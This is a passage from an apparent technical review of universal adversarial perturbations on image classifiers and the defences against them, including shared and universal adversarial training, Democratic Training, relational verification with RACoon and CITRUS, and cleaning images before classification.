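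In the example with pictures A to D, the adversarial risk is 100%. If the pictures are paired at random, all four are vulnerable in one of the three possible pairings and two are vulnerable in each of the others, so the risk averages 67%. For the whole batch, the risk is 50%, which is the universal risk.

These are bounds on risk, but they don't imply that a heap's perturbation is a good universal one. A perturbation made from a small heap fits the pictures in that heap and may have little effect on others.

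### The experiments of 2018

Mummadi and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ budget at which a universal perturbation causes a given error rate, usually 75%, rather than the error rate at a fixed budget. They reported this budget on the 0-to-255 scale, where higher means more robust. For CIFAR-10, they computed perturbations from 5,000 validation images and tested them on 512 test images. They searched for the budget by halving the range ten times, running 200 steps of PGD each time. A better search might have found smaller perturbations, so the reported budgets are upper limits on what each network can withstand.

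| | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 93.25% | 89.70% | 89.94% |
| CIFAR-10: universal perturbation | 14.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes: clean accuracy | 77.57% | 71.84% | 72.74% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes: universal perturbation | 8.4 | 23.9 | 25.6 |
| Cityscapes: clean score | 49.3% | about 45% | about 45% |
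| Cityscapes: universal perturbation, fixed target | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Cityscapes: universal perturbation, any errors | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Cityscapes: per-image perturbation | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet20, which is small by current standards. Mummadi and colleagues fine-tuned it with 36 combinations of training budget and σ at each of three levels of sharedness (1, 8 and 64). With a sharedness of 64, the necessary perturbation grew from 14.9 for the undefended network to 22.7 without reducing clean accuracy. At about 90% clean accuracy, it reached 44.1, almost three times the undefended figure. A sharedness of 8 did about as well as standard training.

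Standard training was already good at limiting shared perturbations, which surprised the researchers. Comparing the best runs of each kind, they estimated that shared training had an advantage of roughly 5 steps at the same clean accuracy. Individual runs were noisier. At 91.4% clean accuracy, one standard and one shared network required the same perturbation, 32.9.

With identical training settings, standard training tends to protect better against universal perturbations. At a training budget of 8 and σ = 0.5, fooling the standard network took a universal perturbation of size 42.3, compared with 29.9 for the network with a sharedness of 64. But the standard network's clean accuracy was 85.4%, while the other network's was 92.0%. Shared training reduces accuracy so little that the trainer can use a larger training budget, which is the source of its advantage.

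Two earlier defences, which train against stored universal perturbations, did worse than every version of adversarial training. They were also slower, at 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 189.

On ImageNet, Mummadi and colleagues used a wide 50-layer network and only 200 of the 1,000 classes, to save computing time. With heaps of 32, the necessary perturbation rose from 8.4 to 14.9, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. In the table's pair of runs, shared training leads by less than 2 steps, a small gap given how erratic the measurements were. For example, raising the training budget of a standard network from 6 to 10 at σ = 0.5 lowered its figure from 23.9 to 13.9. At a clean accuracy of about 67%, the gap was no wider, with 30.1 for the shared network and 28.9 for the standard one.

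Cityscapes is a collection of street scenes in which the network has to label every pixel as road, pedestrian, vegetation and so on. Mummadi and colleagues shrank the pictures to 1,024 × 512 pixels, which still left over half a million pixels to label in each. The clean score in the table is intersection over union. For each class, it is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class in either the prediction or the correct labels. The attacker wanted the network to output the labels of one fixed street scene whatever picture it received, and succeeded when 95% of pixels matched.

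Shared training almost doubled the size of the universal perturbation an attacker needed, from 62.5 with standard adversarial training to 111.7. It did worse against per-image attacks, which needed a perturbation of only 5.9, compared with 11 for the standard network. Mummadi and colleagues chose training settings that gave the two networks similar scores on clean images, which meant a training budget of 30 for the shared network and 8 for the standard one. They tested the universal perturbations on only 16 pictures, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

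This result is compatible with the inequality, which compares two risks for the same network. For both networks, the universal perturbation has to be larger than the per-image one, by a factor of about 6 for the standard network and 19 for the shared one. A leaderboard score for per-image attacks therefore gives an upper bound on the damage from shared perturbations, but it can rank two networks in the wrong order because how far each network falls below its bound depends on how it was trained.

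Mummadi and colleagues suggested an explanation based on how the two kinds of perturbation change a picture. A per-image perturbation can add structure from the target scene, such as the texture of vegetation, and destroy existing structure. In their example, it weakened the edges of windowsills on a building. A universal perturbation can't do this because the windowsills are somewhere else in the next picture, so it has to add stronger patterns from the target scene instead.

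A single perturbation applied to many images can't erase the edges in all of them at once. Training against shared perturbations therefore mostly exposes the network to added structure, which it learns to ignore. The network gets less practice with weakened edges, which an attacker who perturbs each image separately can still exploit.

The explanation fits the Cityscapes figures, though the direct evidence for it is a visual comparison of perturbations on one scene. The universal perturbations also look as this explanation would lead us to expect. Those used against the undefended CIFAR-10 network resembled faint, fine-grained noise, while the one used against the Cityscapes network with shared training dominated the picture and showed recognisable parts of the target scene. People would notice an attack that needs 111.7 steps out of 255.

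### The ceiling for current classifiers

RobustBench ranks a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) first for CIFAR-10. The network labels 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% under attack with a budget of 8/255. If 73.71% is its true robust accuracy, no shared perturbation within that budget can raise its error rate above 26.29% or change more than 20% of images from a correct label to a wrong one.

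For ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the best leaderboard model has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, according to Bunzel. A shared perturbation could then cause errors on at most 37.88% of images, including about 17 points from images the model would otherwise classify correctly. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the leaderboard doesn't include every strong result. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large vision transformer on web-scale image data and beat the previous L∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points. The best leaderboard score before then was 59.56%, so the new robust accuracy is about 71%, which lowers the ceiling on errors to about 29%.

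Networks of ordinary size are much less robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had 44.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. At that accuracy, the inequality allows a shared perturbation to cause errors on more than half of all images. The same design had 21.26% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the inequality alone guarantees almost no protection.

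All these ceilings are a little too low, because measured scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. The same ResNet-18 scored 56.96% on CIFAR-10 under a single-step attack, 49.12% under twenty steps of PGD, and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Using only the single-step attack would have put the ceiling at 43% errors, but it is at least 56%.

AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some defences too. Bunzel's 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is an AutoAttack score for MeanSparse, an add-on to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues that suppresses small variations in its internal activations. RobustBench also lists results from a stronger attack, which replaces the add-on with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This attack reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the add-on, and the same kind of attack reduced MeanSparse's CIFAR-100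 score from 44.78% to 42.25%. Another CIFAR-10 defence, built around a layer that solves a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused perturbations computed on the network it was based on.

This history is a reason for caution about the highest recent figure. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reported 76.4% on CIFAR-10 for the network from Bartoldson and colleagues with another add-on, compared with 74.1% for the original network under the same evaluation. The add-on compares each picture's internal features with a typical example of each class, computed partly from the network's own predictions for the current batch. A small change to a picture can make these examples jump, which misleads gradient-based attacks. Wang acknowledged the problem, and also used Square Attack and attacked smoother substitutes for the defence. Still, the gain is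 only 2.3 points, and MeanSparse lost about as much to one stronger attack.

If a shared perturbation of size 8/255 made the leading CIFAR-10 network mislabel 40% of the test images, the inequality would still hold, but the network's robust accuracy would be at most 60% and the published score would be wrong. Only a certified bound, which proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, could rule this out.

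A bigger training run would lower the ceiling only slowly. The leading CIFAR-10 network already trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to many smaller runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. From a small study, they estimated that people would also classify only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because around a tenth no longer look like their original class. If both estimates are right, the ceiling that the inequality gives for shared perturbations can't fall much below 10% at this perturbation size.

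Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared leaderboard models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This loss is a reason to use shared training for a defender who worries only about universal perturbations.

The ceiling on how many images a shared perturbation can fool applies only within the budget, and it rises quickly for larger perturbations. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), an adversarially trained ResNet50 had a robust accuracy of 61.6% at 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255.

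### Which errors adversarial training removes

The same experiments give some idea of what adversarial training changes inside the budget. Crawford and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses an attacker can exploit. A network may rely on non-robust features, which help predict the class but can be altered by a small perturbation. It may also have what they call adversarial bugs, which are blind spots specific to one set of trained parameters and have little to do with the data.

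To tell features from bugs, the researchers trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. Copies tend to learn the same features but should have different bugs. The researchers measured how much the copies' average output differed between the original picture and the attacked one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then divided this by the typical distance between clean pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the perturbation changed the copies' output about as much as replacing the picture with one of the target class would. A result near 0 suggests a bug.

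For an undefended ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, attacks with a budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy to 66.5%, and 64% of the successful attacks had results below 0.1. At 8/255, almost every attack succeeded and only 0.2% had results below 0.1. Bugs are therefore easier to exploit when the budget is tiny, while PGD mostly alters features at larger budgets.

The adversarially trained network still labelled 78.8% of pictures correctly at 5/255, so it had lost most of the bugs that an attacker could reach with very small perturbations. Its features had also become harder to alter, as the average perturbation needed rose from about 3/255 to 13/255, which is beyond the usual budget. Some bugs remained, and 37% of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 had results below 0.1. At 32/255, 3.5% did, and the attacks again worked almost entirely by altering features.

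These two effects are separable. Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It removed many of the bugs but left the size of the perturbation needed to alter features at about 3/255.

The fourfold increase for features probably matters more for shared perturbations. If Mummadi and colleagues are right, a universal perturbation works by adding structure that the network associates with some class, which sounds much more like altering a feature than exploiting a blind spot near one picture. This would also help explain why standard adversarial training made universal perturbations on CIFAR-10 about two and a half times as large, even though each perturbation in training was for a single picture. However, Crawford and colleagues attacked each picture separately, so nobody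 has checked whether the perturbations that carry over between networks also carry over between pictures.

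## The case for defences aimed at shared perturbations

An attacker who sticks a patterned film over a camera lens adds the same pattern to every picture and can't adapt it to the scene. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, argue that attacks like this are more realistic than per-image attacks, because attackers often can't compute and apply a new perturbation in real time. If they are right, a defender who uses per-image adversarial training loses clean accuracy to stop attacks that rarely happen. Shared adversarial training reduces that loss by making a few pictures share each perturbation, and other defences don't target per-image attacks at all.

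### Training a network and one perturbation together

*Universal Adversarial Training* minimises the universal risk directly, with one perturbation δ for the whole training set. Earlier researchers had thought this infeasible because of the cost of computing a new universal perturbation after every update. The solution was to keep the old perturbation and improve it a little each time:

1. Take a batch, add the current δ to every picture, and update the network's parameters to lower the loss.
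2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, averaged over the batch. Move every value of δ by the full budget ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project δ back within the budget and keep it for the next batch.

One update hardly changes the network, so a perturbation that worked on the last batch is a good starting point for the next. The step in the second line is so coarse that, if δ starts at zero, each of its values can only be −ε, 0 or ε.

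Training against a shared perturbation takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version gets the gradients for both the perturbation and the network's weights from the same backward pass, so it takes almost no longer than ordinary training. Adversarial training with seven steps of PGD takes about eight times as long as ordinary training.

The researchers compared wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack:

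| Training | Clean accuracy | Under a universal perturbation | Under per-image PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign update | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam update | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |

Under a universal perturbation, universal training with the sign update gives 5.7 points higher accuracy than PGD training. The whole lead comes from clean accuracy, because the perturbation lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.2 points and the universally trained network's by 1.7. Per-image training does stop universal perturbations, but this is good evidence that it sacrifices more clean accuracy than necessary to do so.

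The PGD-trained network also shows that the bound from the risk inequality can be loose. Its per-image accuracy was 45.8%, so a shared perturbation could cause errors on at most 54.2% of images, but the strongest one the researchers found caused errors on 13.9%.

The argument for universal training was stronger on ImageNet. Per-image attacks limited to 2/255 are often enough to seriously damage an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy, while work on universal perturbations usually allows 10/255. Nobody had an ImageNet network that could resist per-image attacks at 10/255, so defenders who wanted protection at that size had to target universal perturbations directly. A universal perturbation cut the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from 56.4% to 3.9%. With universal training, AlexNet scored 49.5% on clean images and 42.0% under attack. The version of the training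 that needed less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. A ResNet-101 did much better, scoring 74.4% under attack, compared with 7.2% for an undefended copy.

### Repairing a network by making its features share the work

Universal adversarial training requires the full training set and a full training run, and someone who downloads a finished network may not have the data or be able to do the training. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) presents a repair for this situation that requires access to the network's parameters and a set of clean images no larger than 5% of the training set.

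Their method grew out of a measurement inside the network. Take the activations of one layer, convert them into numbers p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1 with a softmax, and compute the Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

The entropy is high when many neurons are about equally active and low when a few dominate. The last pooling layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 outputs, so its entropy can't exceed log 2048, or about 7.6. For clean ImageNet pictures it was 7.1, as if some 1,200 outputs were equally active. A targeted universal perturbation, which is designed to make the network assign every picture to one chosen class, lowered it to 5.6, as if only about 280 were.

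Sun and colleagues repeated the measurement at several depths. In shallow layers, clean and perturbed pictures had similar entropy. In the middle layers, some perturbed pictures had lower entropy than the clean ones, and in the deepest layers the two groups separated clearly. When the researchers fed the network the perturbation alone, its entropy was also low in the deep layers, and the entropy of the perturbed pictures followed it closely. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains a few features strong enough to override the picture's own.

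Democratic Training teaches the network to classify pictures correctly even when a few features dominate:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures.
2. Change each picture's pixel values step by step to lower the entropy of the last pooling or dense layer, keeping every value within the budget.
3. Compute α × (cross-entropy on the low-entropy pictures) + (1 − α) × (cross-entropy on the clean ones), using the correct labels for both.
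4. Update the parameters to lower this sum, and take the next batch.

Step 2 makes a separate perturbation for each image, so the procedure is per-image adversarial training with a different goal for the attack. It imitates a side effect of universal perturbations without computing any. This saves a lot of work on ImageNet, where a defence that trains on stored targeted perturbations may need some for each of the 1,000 target classes.

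The experiments covered seven networks: three for ImageNet and one each for sign-language letters, everyday objects, satellite photographs and CIFAR-10. For each network, the researchers computed eight perturbations with randomly chosen target classes. These sent an average of 79.4% of pictures to the target class before the repair and 2.8% afterwards. Accuracy on perturbed pictures rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on unperturbed pictures fell by about 2 percentage points. The repair took an average of 19 minutes on one graphics card. VGG19, an older ImageNet network, had the weakest result, labelling only 43.1% of perturbed pictures correctly after the repair.

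Perturbations from four other attack methods, including a visible patch covering 2% of the picture, also succeeded less than 3% of the time on average.

### How Democratic Training compares with other repairs

Sun and colleagues gave adversarial training the same number of clean pictures and attack steps. After per-image training with known targets, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 10.4 points. Without known targets, attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 16.8 points. Fine-tuning on ten stored universal perturbations did not reduce clean accuracy, but attacks still succeeded 22.3% of the time. These are fair tests of a quick repair, but they provide little evidence about full adversarial training, which uses at least twenty times as many pictures.

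The closest competitor was selective feature regeneration, which inserts extra trainable units into the network to turn features that universal perturbations exploit into more resistant ones. It limited the success rate of targeted attacks to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. However, the network labelled only 46.8% of perturbed pictures correctly, so many pictures that did not get the attacker's chosen label still got a wrong one. The method also changes the network's architecture and needs 25 universal perturbations in advance, each taking more than 40 minutes to generate, plus 2,000 synthetic ones. The attacks still succeeded more than half the time against two methods that limit the size of feature vectors.

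TRADES, a well-known form of per-image adversarial training, reportedly kept 81.6% accuracy under attack and lost 11 points on clean pictures. These figures would fit the CIFAR-10 network alone, which started at 93%. They can't be averages over the six networks used for the other adversarial-training results. Those networks average about 81% on clean pictures before any repair, so an 11-point loss would leave them at 70%, well below the figure under attack. On the CIFAR-10 network, Democratic Training kept 86.0% under attack and lost 3 points on clean pictures, so it probably still does better than TRADES, but by less than the averages suggest.

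### New attacks on the repaired networks

The 2.8% figure comes from perturbations computed on the networks before their repair. A real attacker could compute new ones on the repaired networks. When Sun and colleagues did this for six of the networks, average success rose to 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% for GoogLeNet to 40.9% for the everyday-objects network. Accuracy under attack averaged 48.6%. They call the new success rate very low, which seems generous. It is far below the 81.3% before the repair, but the remaining risk is about eight times what the 2.8% figure suggests.

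They also wrote an attack aimed at the entropy criterion. It adds a second term, weighted by ρ, to the attacker's loss to keep the layer's entropy from falling. On the original ResNet50, with ρ = 0.5, perturbed pictures had an entropy of 7.07, almost the same as clean ones. The attack still succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% without the extra term. An attacker can therefore avoid the drop in entropy and succeed almost as often, which suggests that most universal perturbations cause the drop but don't depend on it.

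The repaired ResNet50 also resisted these perturbations, with attack success rates of 0.1% or less at every ρ. But the rate was also 0.1% with the extra term switched off, which leaves the ordinary attack, and that attack had reached 11.5% when recomputed on the repaired network. The researchers therefore appear to have computed the entropy-aware perturbations on the original network and then tested them on the repaired one. A harder test would compute a perturbation on the repaired network while holding its entropy at the normal level.

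The repair was even less effective against untargeted universal perturbations, which may produce any wrong label. These changed 90.7% of labels on average before the repair and 30.0% after it. After the repair, they still changed 55.9% of labels on VGG19, where they had caused no clear drop in entropy.

### Why separate proofs are loose for a shared perturbation

All these figures depend on the attacks that researchers happened to try. A verifier instead tries to prove that no permitted perturbation can succeed. Most verifiers work on networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The verifier encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. Let the margin of picture i be the score of its correct class minus that of a rival class. The result is a linear function that the margin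 can't fall below:

marginᵢ(δ) ≥ aᵢ + Lᵢ · δ

As with a linear classifier, the worst case for one picture is aᵢ − ε × (|Lᵢ₁| + |Lᵢ₂| + …). The picture is safe if this is positive for every rival class.

Suppose there are two pictures and one pixel value to perturb by δ, which can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Let the margins be 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. Each can drop to −0.5, so a verifier that treats the pictures separately can't certify either. But the margins always add up to 1, so they can't both be negative. Any shared perturbation therefore leaves at least one picture correctly labelled, and the guaranteed accuracy is 50% instead of zero.

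Relational verification uses facts like this, which concern several runs of the same network at once. For n pictures, give each a weight λᵢ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted average of the margins is then at least

G = (λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ) − ε × the sum over pixel values j of |λ₁L₁ⱼ + … + λₙLₙⱼ|

If G is positive for at least one choice of weights, no permitted perturbation makes every margin negative. The absolute value now applies to the combined slopes, so slopes that point in opposite directions cancel. In the example, equal weights cancel them completely and G is 0.5.

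### RACoon

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, built a verifier called RACoon on this formula. An earlier relational verifier required all runs to use the same δ but computed the linear bounds for each picture separately. When a ReLU's input z could be positive or negative, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, but the best α for one picture may not be the best for a group. RACoon therefore uses gradient ascent on G to jointly adjust the weights λ and the α values for several pictures.

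Doing this for every subset of a large group would take too long, so RACoon proceeds in stages:

1. Try to verify each picture separately, and set aside those that pass.
2. From the rest, choose up to about ten that came closest to passing, and refine the bounds jointly for small subsets of them.
3. Give all the bounds to an optimiser, which finds the largest number of pictures that one δ could make the network mislabel without contradicting any bound.

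The remaining pictures give a guaranteed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Banerjee and Singh certified ten pictures at a time and averaged over ten groups:

| Network and training | Budget | Pictures verified separately | Earlier relational verifier | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 1/255 | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| Small, PGD | 3/255 | 21% | 26% | 29% |
| Medium, interval bounds | 3/255 | 46% | 50% | 71% |
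| Small, interval bounds | 6/255 | 17% | 17% | 39% |
| Small, DiffAI | 8/255 | 16% | 20% | 30% |

Training with interval bounds gives every pixel value a range, computes the resulting range of each output, and adjusts the network until the correct class scores highest even in the worst case. DiffAI is a related method. Networks trained this way are easier to verify, and the two trained with interval bounds gained most from RACoon. Some of the gain comes from adjusting α at all, which the two older verifiers in the comparison did not do, so the links between pictures don't account for all of it.

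RACoon takes under 12 seconds for a group of ten images, even on the largest convolutional network tested. Banerjee and Singh could certify much larger perturbations for handwritten digits. At 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 51 grey levels, a medium-sized network had a guaranteed accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 80.5% when they verified each digit separately.

### Training a network that is easier to certify

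Xu and Singh developed CITRUS, a training method for certificates of this kind. It starts from the idea of a k-common perturbation, which fools at least k images. A perturbation that fools only one image is no use to an attacker who wants to fool many, so training can concentrate on those that fool at least two.

Finding all of these exactly would be too expensive. But if a perturbation fools picture A and at least one other picture, it belongs to the set of perturbations that fool some picture other than A. A can therefore train on the other pictures' perturbations and skip its own:

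1. Take a batch of five pictures and use PGD to find an adversarial perturbation for each.
2. Add to each picture the four perturbations that belong to the others.
3. Draw a small box around each result, with a radius τ smaller than ε, and compute the range of outputs for the whole box.
4. Update the network so that the correct class wins throughout all 20 boxes.

The boxes don't cover every dangerous perturbation, so the training itself proves nothing. The proof comes from running RACoon on the finished network. Xu and Singh used a seven-layer network, five layers of it convolutional, and certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in groups of five. These are the results at 8/255:

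| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy under a shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 48.94% | 39.05% |
| SABR (small boxes around each picture's own perturbation) | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TAPS (interval bounds combined with PGD) | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS with each picture's own perturbation added | 50.24% | 40.06% |
| Per-image PGD | 87.25% | 0.0% |
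| Universal adversarial training | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Universal adversarial training, one perturbation per class | 94.91% | 1.51% |

Adding each picture's own perturbation back into CITRUS raised certified accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 13. This clearly shows that per-image protection can reduce clean accuracy more than a defence against shared perturbations requires. At 2/255, CITRUS had the best clean accuracy (83.45%) and the best certified accuracy (66.98%) of the certified methods. It also led on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at 1/255, but with only 35.62% clean and 26.27% certified accuracy. Training for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 took almost 20 hours on a desktop graphics card, about five times as long as SABR.

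The figures in the last three rows are near zero because RACoon couldn't prove anything useful about those networks, and they don't show that an attacker can break them. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, the network with 94.3% clean accuracy was still 91.6% accurate under the strongest universal perturbation tried. If the network in the table is equivalent, its true accuracy under such perturbations is between 0.87% and 91.6%. A defender can choose a network with about 40% proven accuracy and 63% clean accuracy, or one with no useful proof that does far better on clean pictures and against every universal perturbation researchers have tried on it.

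### What the certificates cover

A certificate for a group of five pictures guarantees that at least a certain number of them will be correctly labelled under any single perturbation within the budget. Averaging over all the groups gives a valid guarantee for the whole test set, because the calculation allows a different perturbation for each group, and an attacker who must use one perturbation everywhere can't do more damage than that. For pictures outside the test set, the results support only a statistical estimate, which assumes that new pictures come from the same source.

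The guarantee also holds only within the certified budget, so a certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover a perturbation of 10/255. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that RACoon, like other deterministic verifiers, doesn't scale to networks for ImageNet.

A verifier can tighten loose bounds with branch and bound, which treats the cases where one ReLU's input is positive and negative separately. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so its bounds have no slack. If the verifier still can't finish the proof, it splits another ReLU. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) developed the first scalable branch-and-bound verifier for relational properties, including resistance to universal perturbations, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*.

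Progress since then has been modest. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe relational verification as "much underexplored". Their verifier splits on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs, whereas RABBit splits on its value in one run. This gave a tighter bound in a small worked example. They applied the verifier to a different property, whether similar inputs always give similar outputs, and their image tests used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Their idea might help with universal perturbations, which also involve several related runs, but it would need to be extended from pairs of inputs to larger groups.

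### Per-image attacks on networks with universal training

A network trained only against shared perturbations can remain highly vulnerable to per-image attacks. On CIFAR-10, the two versions of universal adversarial training had almost identical accuracy under a universal perturbation (91.8% and 91.6%), but 17.2% and 2.6% under per-image PGD. Accuracy under universal perturbations therefore gives almost no information about per-image robustness. Even the better of the two networks was far less robust to per-image PGD than the PGD-trained network, which had 45.8% accuracy. These per-image figures come from a single attack, and AutoAttack would probably lower them.

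Xu and Singh warn that their method could give a false sense of security wherever per-image attacks are feasible. Such attacks usually aren't feasible with a film on a camera lens, but they are against a website that checks uploaded pictures, because the attacker has the picture in advance and as much time as needed to find a perturbation that works. Defenders who can't rule out per-image attacks shouldn't rely on these methods alone.

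### Multi-attacks on networks with universal training

Protection against untargeted universal perturbations doesn't imply protection against multi-attacks either. In the linear model with orthogonal directions, an L2 budget of 0.5 can change about 100 labels at once when each boundary lies 0.05 away. That is only 3.3% of 3,000 pictures, so the network would get an excellent score on a test with universal perturbations. But for any 100 or so pictures the attacker chooses, there is a perturbation within that budget that changes all their labels.

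The same thing can happen with real scores. A network that keeps 91.8% accuracy under the worst universal perturbation still misclassifies 820 of 10,000 test pictures. All 160 pictures on a multi-attack's list could be among those 820. A universal score limits multi-attacks only when the list makes up a large part of the test set.

Per-image accuracy is more informative for short lists. Based on the PGD scores, the estimated chance that ten random pictures are all individually vulnerable is about 0.2% for the PGD-trained network, 15% for universal training with the sign update, and 77% for universal training with the Adam update. A multi-attack may still fail on such a list, but universal training is much less of an obstacle to it than per-image training.

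Democratic Training may not help much against a multi-attack. It counters perturbations in which a few dominant features pull all the pictures towards one class. A multi-attack has to send different pictures to different classes, so a single dominant feature would be of little use. Democratic Training's weaker results against untargeted perturbations are another reason for doubt.

Relational certificates apply to multi-attacks within the budget because they cover every shared perturbation, whatever the attacker's purpose. If RACoon guarantees that at least one picture in a group of five stays correct, no such attack can give wrong labels to all five, or to every picture in a longer list that contains them. However, the guarantee may not identify which picture stays correct, so an attacker could get around it by taking one picture from each of many groups. To rule out a successful attack on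 that list, the defender would have to run the verifier again on the list itself.

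## The case for cleaning the image before classification

Adversarial training and its variants all change the network's parameters. A defender who uses someone else's classifier often can't do that, but can still compress or blur a picture before submitting it. The same cleaning step works in front of any classifier. It also doesn't require the defender to guess the attack, whereas adversarial training focuses on a particular attack, as Guo and colleagues pointed out.

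There is good reason to expect cleaning to work, because an attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel values, and its effect comes from thousands of tiny changes that add up inside the network. Compression or blurring leaves a cat recognisable but may destroy a pattern that raises some pixel values by 8 steps and lowers others by 8.

### What each transformation does to a perturbation

Blurring replaces each value with an average of its neighbourhood. If the perturbation is a fine checkerboard of +8 and −8, any 3 × 3 square has five values of one sign and four of the other, so a plain average shrinks the pattern to less than one step. But a broad patch of +8 passes through almost unchanged, and blurring also removes fine detail from the picture. A bilateral filter reduces this damage by averaging only neighbours with similar values, which keeps strong edges sharp while smoothing out faint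 patterns.

Bit-depth reduction does not shrink the average perturbation. Storing each value in 3 bits leaves levels about 36 steps apart. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 steps vanishes for 78% of them, but the other 22% cross a rounding boundary and jump by 36 steps, so the average change is still 8. A network that adds up evidence from many pixels would receive a perturbation that is noisier but just as strong on average.

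JPEG compression also uses rounding, but applies it more usefully. It rewrites each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine, and rounds the strength of each, most coarsely for the fine ones. Fine patterns in photographs are mostly weak, so their strengths round to zero, and usually still do when a perturbation adds a small amount to them. JPEG rounds smooth patterns less coarsely, so a perturbation made of them survives better.

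Cropping and rescaling an image change the perturbation's position and scale. Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarged each to full size, and averaged the network's predictions. The enlargement stretches every pattern about two and a half times, so a perturbation tuned to the network's filters at one size reaches them at a different size.

Total-variation minimisation discards each pixel value with a probability of one half and then looks for a simple picture z that fits the rest:

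find z that minimises (mismatch with the kept values) + 0.03 × TV(z)

The total variation, TV(z), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Erasing a faint, busy pattern reduces TV a lot and adds little mismatch, so the solution tends to leave the pattern out. The solution keeps the outline of a cat because erasing it would add far more mismatch.

Image quilting goes furthest in cleaning the image, replacing every 5 × 5 patch with a close match from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs. None of the attacker's pixel values reach the classifier, so the perturbation can act only by changing which library patch is the closest match.

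### What Guo and colleagues claimed

Guo and colleagues tested five of these methods on ImageNet against four per-image attacks on a ResNet-50, which labelled 76% of clean images correctly. Without cleaning, most of the attacks succeeded almost every time. Without retraining the network, averaging over crops gave the right label for 40–60% of attacked images, and total-variation minimisation and quilting for 30–40%.

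Retraining the network on cleaned images helped a great deal, and quilting then stopped 80–90% of attacks computed on the original network. When the attacker had the retrained network but did not know about the cleaning step, accuracy under attack was between 31% and 50% for cropping, total-variation minimisation and quilting, while JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak. The main claim was that the best defences eliminated 60% of these attacks and 90% of those computed on the original network.

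These results weaken the argument that cleaning needs no retraining. The retrained networks also lost accuracy on clean images, scoring between 65% and 70%.

Guo and colleagues argued that random cleaning is especially hard to beat because the attacker needs a perturbation that works on every version of the picture the cleaning might produce. They compared this to the difficulty of finding a universal perturbation. But a universal perturbation already works on thousands of different pictures, so an attacker who has one has already solved a similar problem. The perturbation may still fail after cleaning, but results for per-image attacks are a poor guide to whether it will.

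### How a defender could estimate a shared perturbation

Unlike per-image perturbations, a shared perturbation can't adapt to each image, so a defender who sees many images carrying it can estimate it by averaging them.

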